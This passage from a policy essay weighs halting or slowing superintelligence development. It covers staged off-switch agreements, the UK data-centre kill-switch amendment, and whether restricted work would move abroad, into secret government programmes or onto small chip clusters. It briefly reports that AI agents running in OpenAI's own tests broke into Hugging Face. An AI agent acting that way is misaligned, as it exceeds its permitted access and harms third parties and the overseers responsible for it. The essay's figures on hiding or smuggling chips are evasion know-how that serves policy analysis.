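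Barnett and Scher admit that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for a halt. In the earlier cases, the technology often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, to armies as well as businesses, before progress has to stop. AI is also harder to monitor, because the same data centres are also used for harmless work. Scher and colleagues similarly say that a precedent shows governments can put a measure into effect, not that it will succeed.

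A halt would also have to meet a higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries generally regard as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard even one comparable failure of a halt would be a disaster.

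Arms control has also been slow. Negotiators worked on START intermittently for nine years. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, nine years of talks would let a developer match a 10²⁴ FLOP run of today with about

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do that in less than two hours. An AI treaty can't take as long as START did unless governments restrict chips and research in the meantime.

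### Building the off switch in stages

MIRI answers that governments can build an off switch before they agree to use it. Scher and colleagues illustrate one way this might happen, without recommending it. The United States and China would start by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Next they would open secure lines of communication, notify each other before major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and the locations of their data centres. In the third stage they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how chips are used. The full agreement would follow.

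The two countries have already taken some small steps of this kind without having to accept MIRI's view of superintelligence first. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. The hotline of September 2026 is close to another of MIRI's suggestions, which Scher and colleagues had listed among the things governments could do immediately.

Barnett and Scher also suggest that an off switch could have several levels, for different lengths of halt and different kinds of AI activity. A government that would never accept a halt of several decades might agree to stop one dangerous type of training for six months, and the inspections needed for that would be useful if it later wanted a longer or broader halt.

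A disaster could create the political will that is still missing. Governments have responded to frightening events before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The ban left out underground tests, and the two countries took another 11 years to agree to limit their size. Barnett and Scher think an AI emergency could prompt serious efforts to halt development, "but only if humanity survives" it.

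The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a mild test of this idea. OpenAI paused some of its training, but the American government's response was much weaker. A worse accident might frighten the government into supporting a halt, but fear could also lead it to take over the AI companies and race harder. That would resemble what Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, which they consider extremely dangerous. Having an off switch available might affect which it chose. If inspectors already knew where the chips were, a president could order a halt that same week. Without that preparation, racing might look like the only policy ready to use.

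Even in a staged plan, building the off switch requires some of the political will that is missing. People who oppose a halt have good reason to oppose anything that would make one easier, and foreign inspections would be expensive and unpopular long before anyone used the switch.

Each part needs less political will if it is also useful for something else. The United States already has a reason to track exported chips, because it wants to keep them out of China. It also has its own reasons to monitor AI companies for cyberattacks and to know where large data centres are. These parts could go ahead even under a president who doesn't believe superintelligence is possible. But very few politicians have a reason to let Chinese officials count chips in Texas, unless they want to prepare for a joint halt or slowdown.

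The parts that are easiest to build may make the rest harder. If chip tracking is first used against China, Chinese officials would have little reason to trust it as the basis of a joint agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls, and each aim makes the other harder to achieve. Scher and colleagues' third stage would test political will better than any statement, because the two governments would have to try out ways of checking each other's chips. Failure in a few data centres would mean they couldn't do it everywhere.

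### Whether the effort is wasted

How likely does an agreement have to be to justify working for it? Take the earlier illustrative calculation for a halt that usually works, but give governments only a 5% chance of acting instead of 50%. The fallback would then reduce the overall risk by

*p* × *d* × *a* × *h* = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0048,

or about half a percentage point. To achieve the same, alignment researchers would have to cut the chance of failure from 20% to about 19.5%. With a 0.5% chance that governments act, the benefit would be ten times smaller, and the money might well do more good in alignment research. So the argument for giving up on an agreement needs the chance to be very small, and neither the polls nor the history of arms control supports that much confidence.

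Most of the diplomats, lawyers and people who know how to inspect data centres who would work on an agreement wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research. Money and some researchers can move more easily between the two. MIRI faced a choice between them when it turned from research to policy, but an organisation with a stronger record in alignment research could reasonably choose differently.

The tools for enforcing a halt would be useful even if governments never agreed to one, because a joint slowdown with China would also depend on them. Building them would be wasted effort only if governments refused even to slow down, and in that case Amodei's plan would also fail.

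## The reply that development would move elsewhere

A government that wanted to halt development might still not do so if it expected others to continue. David Sacks used roughly this argument against the September calls to slow down, and AI developers have applied it to themselves. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race to superintelligence by saying he believes it would happen without him. They call this a collective action problem, because developers who fear the outcome keep building when each expects the others to.

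Displacement is the movement of restricted work beyond the restriction's reach. The work can go to a rival company, another country, a secret government programme, or small groups of chips using better methods. A measure that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

### To a rival company

The 2026 pauses applied only to the companies that chose them, and even within OpenAI, most of the chips taken from Astra-class models went to other models.

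If a laboratory had to stop, its staff and investors could try to start again under another name in the same country. This is the easiest kind of move to prevent, because a national law can bind every developer in the country. One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore like to make it illegal to found or invest in a new AI laboratory. Such a strict law would leave the staff and investors few options at home, but they could still go abroad.

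### To another country

If a country stops development alone, the delay lasts until its nearest rival reaches the same point. Scher and colleagues estimate that the delay would be about six months if the United States stopped alone and a couple of years if it stopped together with China.

Slowing down doesn't get around this limit. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, and China advances as fast as the United States would have done without slowing. If the United States slows to a fraction *s* of that speed, China draws level after

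*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

A six-month lead over China allows a complete stop (*s* = 0) for six months before China catches up, or half speed for twelve. In both cases the world's most advanced AI ends up six months behind where it would have been, so slowing down instead of stopping spreads the delay over a longer period without increasing it.

The American lead may now be smaller than six months. Epoch AI reports a four-month gap between downloadable and closed models. This is a rough guide to the American lead because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make many of the strongest downloadable models, though it doesn't compare countries directly. The true lead could be longer, since American companies have unreleased models.

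A unilateral pause might also delay development by more than the length of the leader's current lead, because catching up is easier than going first. A Chinese company can train its models on the output of American ones, but if American companies paused, it would soon have no better models to copy.

The calculation also assumes that China would carry on. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage, but argues that countries leading that race endanger their own security. If Chinese leaders accepted that argument, an American pause might encourage them to slow down too. Such a pause would be a gamble, so Aguirre's version has the United States warn that it may resume if others refuse to stop.

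### The British kill switch

In September 2026, people in Britain debated whether AI development would move elsewhere in response to a measure much smaller than a halt. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with support from more than ten MPs from several parties. ControlAI had worked with him on the amendment.

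The text appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on 16 June. The text would let the government give a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running there, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

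The amendment covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. This seems to leave out models a company is still testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a minister might have had no power over similar agents in a British data centre.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* adds the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

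The UK government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It also said companies have a duty to develop their products safely and invest in secure infrastructure, according to the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*). Parliament had not yet voted.

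Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, formerly of OpenAI, found the refusal understandable. Monitor reports his argument that one country can't make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. The switch would mostly turn off AI in British data centres. Hale (2026) took its headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, from a blunter version of the argument, about superintelligences created in the United States. Those words are probably Kokotajlo's too, rather than a minister's.

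Kokotajlo is right that a British switch couldn't stop an American superintelligence. But the amendment was meant for emergencies, and turning off a British data centre would help if the dangerous system were running in it. His objection doesn't apply to an international switch, since his group recommends joint American and Chinese control of AI chips.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave different reasons for not passing a law against superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he told a Labour Party conference audience that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it. He added that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

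A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban. Even the lawsuit may fail if the training happens abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place there. The case shows how little a national rule can do about a model trained in another country, though it doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law.

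Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence tries to address this by requiring the government to seek a global ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The government declined to back the bill, though Figueiredo reports that it did not rule out narrower measures on national security.

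Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes Sobel's warning to Parliament that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". One developed in Texas could be just as dangerous to Britain, so the international part of his bill matters more than the domestic part. A coalition of the willing would be a start, but it would most need to persuade the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

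### How many chips would have to move

Narayan's point about energy and data centres also counts against the claim that development would move elsewhere. If Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, an American company couldn't escape a halt by moving there. Most other countries would be worse prepared.

How much a developer would have to move depends on the size of the training run. The table shows what it would take to finish a run in one year, using H100s that are busy half the time and cost about $31,000 each, the 2025 price. The power figures cover only the chips.

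| Training run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | about 63 | $2 million | 44 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (PauseAI's limit) | about 630 | $20 million | 440 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 6,300 | $200 million | 4.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's example) | about 63,000 | $2 billion | 44 megawatts |

Sixty-three chips fit in eight ordinary AI servers, which a smuggler could move in a van. Customs officers would catch some of these loads, but too few to rely on. Sixty-three thousand chips need nearly 8,000 servers and a large electricity supply. Only a government or a very big company could collect that many, and it would have trouble hiding them from suppliers or satellites.

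The physical limits are strong if dangerous AI takes about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, but weak if it takes 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that one smuggled run of that size wouldn't be a disaster today. Such runs will become more dangerous as methods improve.

Under a worldwide halt, smugglers would also have to get chips out of registered sites. MIRI's draft would require each country to update its register at least every 90 days, so a missing chip might go unnoticed for that long. In 90 days, about 260 stolen H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cameras and resident inspectors should detect a theft of that size sooner, because the chips would fill more than 30 servers, which would be hard to remove from a monitored building unseen.

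China is harder to restrict than a smuggler because it already has chips, power and its own chip industry, but chip supply still limits what it can do quickly. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Chinese factories make only part of the rest. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power, so China held at most 29%.

Even a small share of global chip production can be enough for a dangerous project. If the world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in a year, factories would have added about 24 million. A country that made 1% of those would have 240,000, enough for nearly four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate of China's output. So although controlling TSMC and its suppliers could keep most countries from building frontier AI, a lasting halt would need China to open its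 own factories to inspectors.

### To a secret government programme

A government that signed an agreement could secretly keep some chips for itself. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly continued to develop them. A participant in the discussion of Plan A expects that the American and Chinese governments could both build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider would have.

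Plan A allows for this, since its team expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, or roughly 225,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. At a single site, that many H100s would draw about 158 megawatts and be easy to find. A government could divide them among 225 sites of 1,000 chips, each drawing less than a megawatt, but it would then have to keep all 225 sites secret.

Suppose each site has a 1% chance of discovery each year, independently of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

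1 − 0.99²²⁵ ≈ 0.90.

If the chance for each site is 0.1%, the total falls to about 20%. Both percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much whistleblowers matter. A government that can frighten its technicians into silence has a much better chance of hiding a programme. Training a single large model across scattered sites is also hard, and MIRI's draft would restrict research into making it easier.

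Plan A also guards against a hidden programme by letting legal research continue. If 98.5% of the chips are in monitored data centres, legal projects have about 66 times as many chips as all the hidden projects combined. A secret project would struggle to overtake them, even though the plan's openness would let it copy some of their discoveries. Under a complete halt, legal projects would make no progress, and a secret one could eventually pass them with far fewer chips. Plan A would lose much of this advantage when its ceiling stopped rising in the mid-2030s.

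Neither design would work well if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with a small number of chips. One critic of Plan A wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such discovery, and either could use it without the other knowing. The agreement would hold only if both were so worried about misalignment that each refused to build a superintelligence even when it couldn't check on the other. The participant called this condition "not impossible", but much harder to meet than what the agreement had required until then.

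### To small groups of chips

A limit on large training runs gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need smaller ones. The critic who wanted to ban new laboratories expects researchers to find such methods. Another participant doubts that small laboratories will, because they estimate that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that this progress depends on scale.

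Work on this route would be hard to detect, and a national halt would do little about methods published in other countries. A worldwide halt could restrict the research itself and keep the results off large clusters. The critic points out that the United States has controlled publication of military radar research since the Second World War, with severe penalties. But radar researchers mostly worked for governments or their contractors, unlike many AI researchers.

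### Slowing down at home while restraining China

Amodei's alternative is to slow American development while holding China back. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that there are other ways to restrain it, that those worries have to be weighed against safety, and that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass three chip-control bills: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Mowshowitz supports them based on what he knows, though he hasn't studied them in full.

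Export controls could make a slowdown last much longer. If they cut China's speed to a fraction *r* of the American speed without a slowdown, China catches up after *L* ÷ (*r* − *s*) months, provided it is still moving faster than the United States. The next table assumes a six-month lead and uses invented speeds.

| American speed | Chinese speed | China draws level after | Delay to the world's most advanced AI by then |
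|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | Half | Never | 6 months for every year it lasts |

This is a good argument for Amodei's plan, which needs no treaty and no foreign inspectors. If the United States has a six-month lead and export controls slow China by 25%, the United States can go at half speed for two years before China catches up. That would delay development longer than a complete American stop would. With a four-month lead, the two years would shrink to 16 months.

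The weak point is the assumption that chip controls would slow China that much. Chinese developers can still read published research and learn from American models, and they are only months behind despite existing controls. A year's delay would also fall far short of the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. They add to Chinese mistrust and give China a reason to build more chip factories, which inspectors would later have to monitor. The critic in the Plan A discussion concedes that keeping American research secret from foreign powers likewise encourages them to invest more in their own.

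The controls could help negotiations in one respect, by giving the United States something to offer. Under MIRI's draft, China would gain access to foreign chips by joining. That offer will be worth less once China can make enough good chips itself. If Amodei's plan is meant to lead to an agreement, the United States should make the offer while China still wants the chips.

### If every country stops

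The reply is strong against a halt in one country. A British halt would hardly affect frontier development, and an American one would probably delay it by months. Anyone who proposes either halt, or Amodei's slowdown, has to explain what happens when a foreign developer catches up.

Under a worldwide halt, development could not legally continue in any country. Anyone who still expects it to move elsewhere has to argue either that a secret project would escape the inspectors or that an important government would refuse to join or later leave. How easily a project could be hidden depends on how much computing power it needs. The evidence suggests that inspectors would probably find a large project, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for small ones, especially if AI methods keep getting more efficient.

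A halt would still be useful even if some development moved elsewhere. If illegal research continued at a tenth of the former speed, ten years of it would produce about as much progress as one year did before. But a single secret project that succeeded would still defeat the purpose of the halt.

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other countries that might develop superintelligence, or suppress their projects. Most countries would have good reasons to join, since members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused could face sanctions. But they are describing a coalition that is "very ASI-concerned", meaning very worried about artificial superintelligence. In 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop its own developers.
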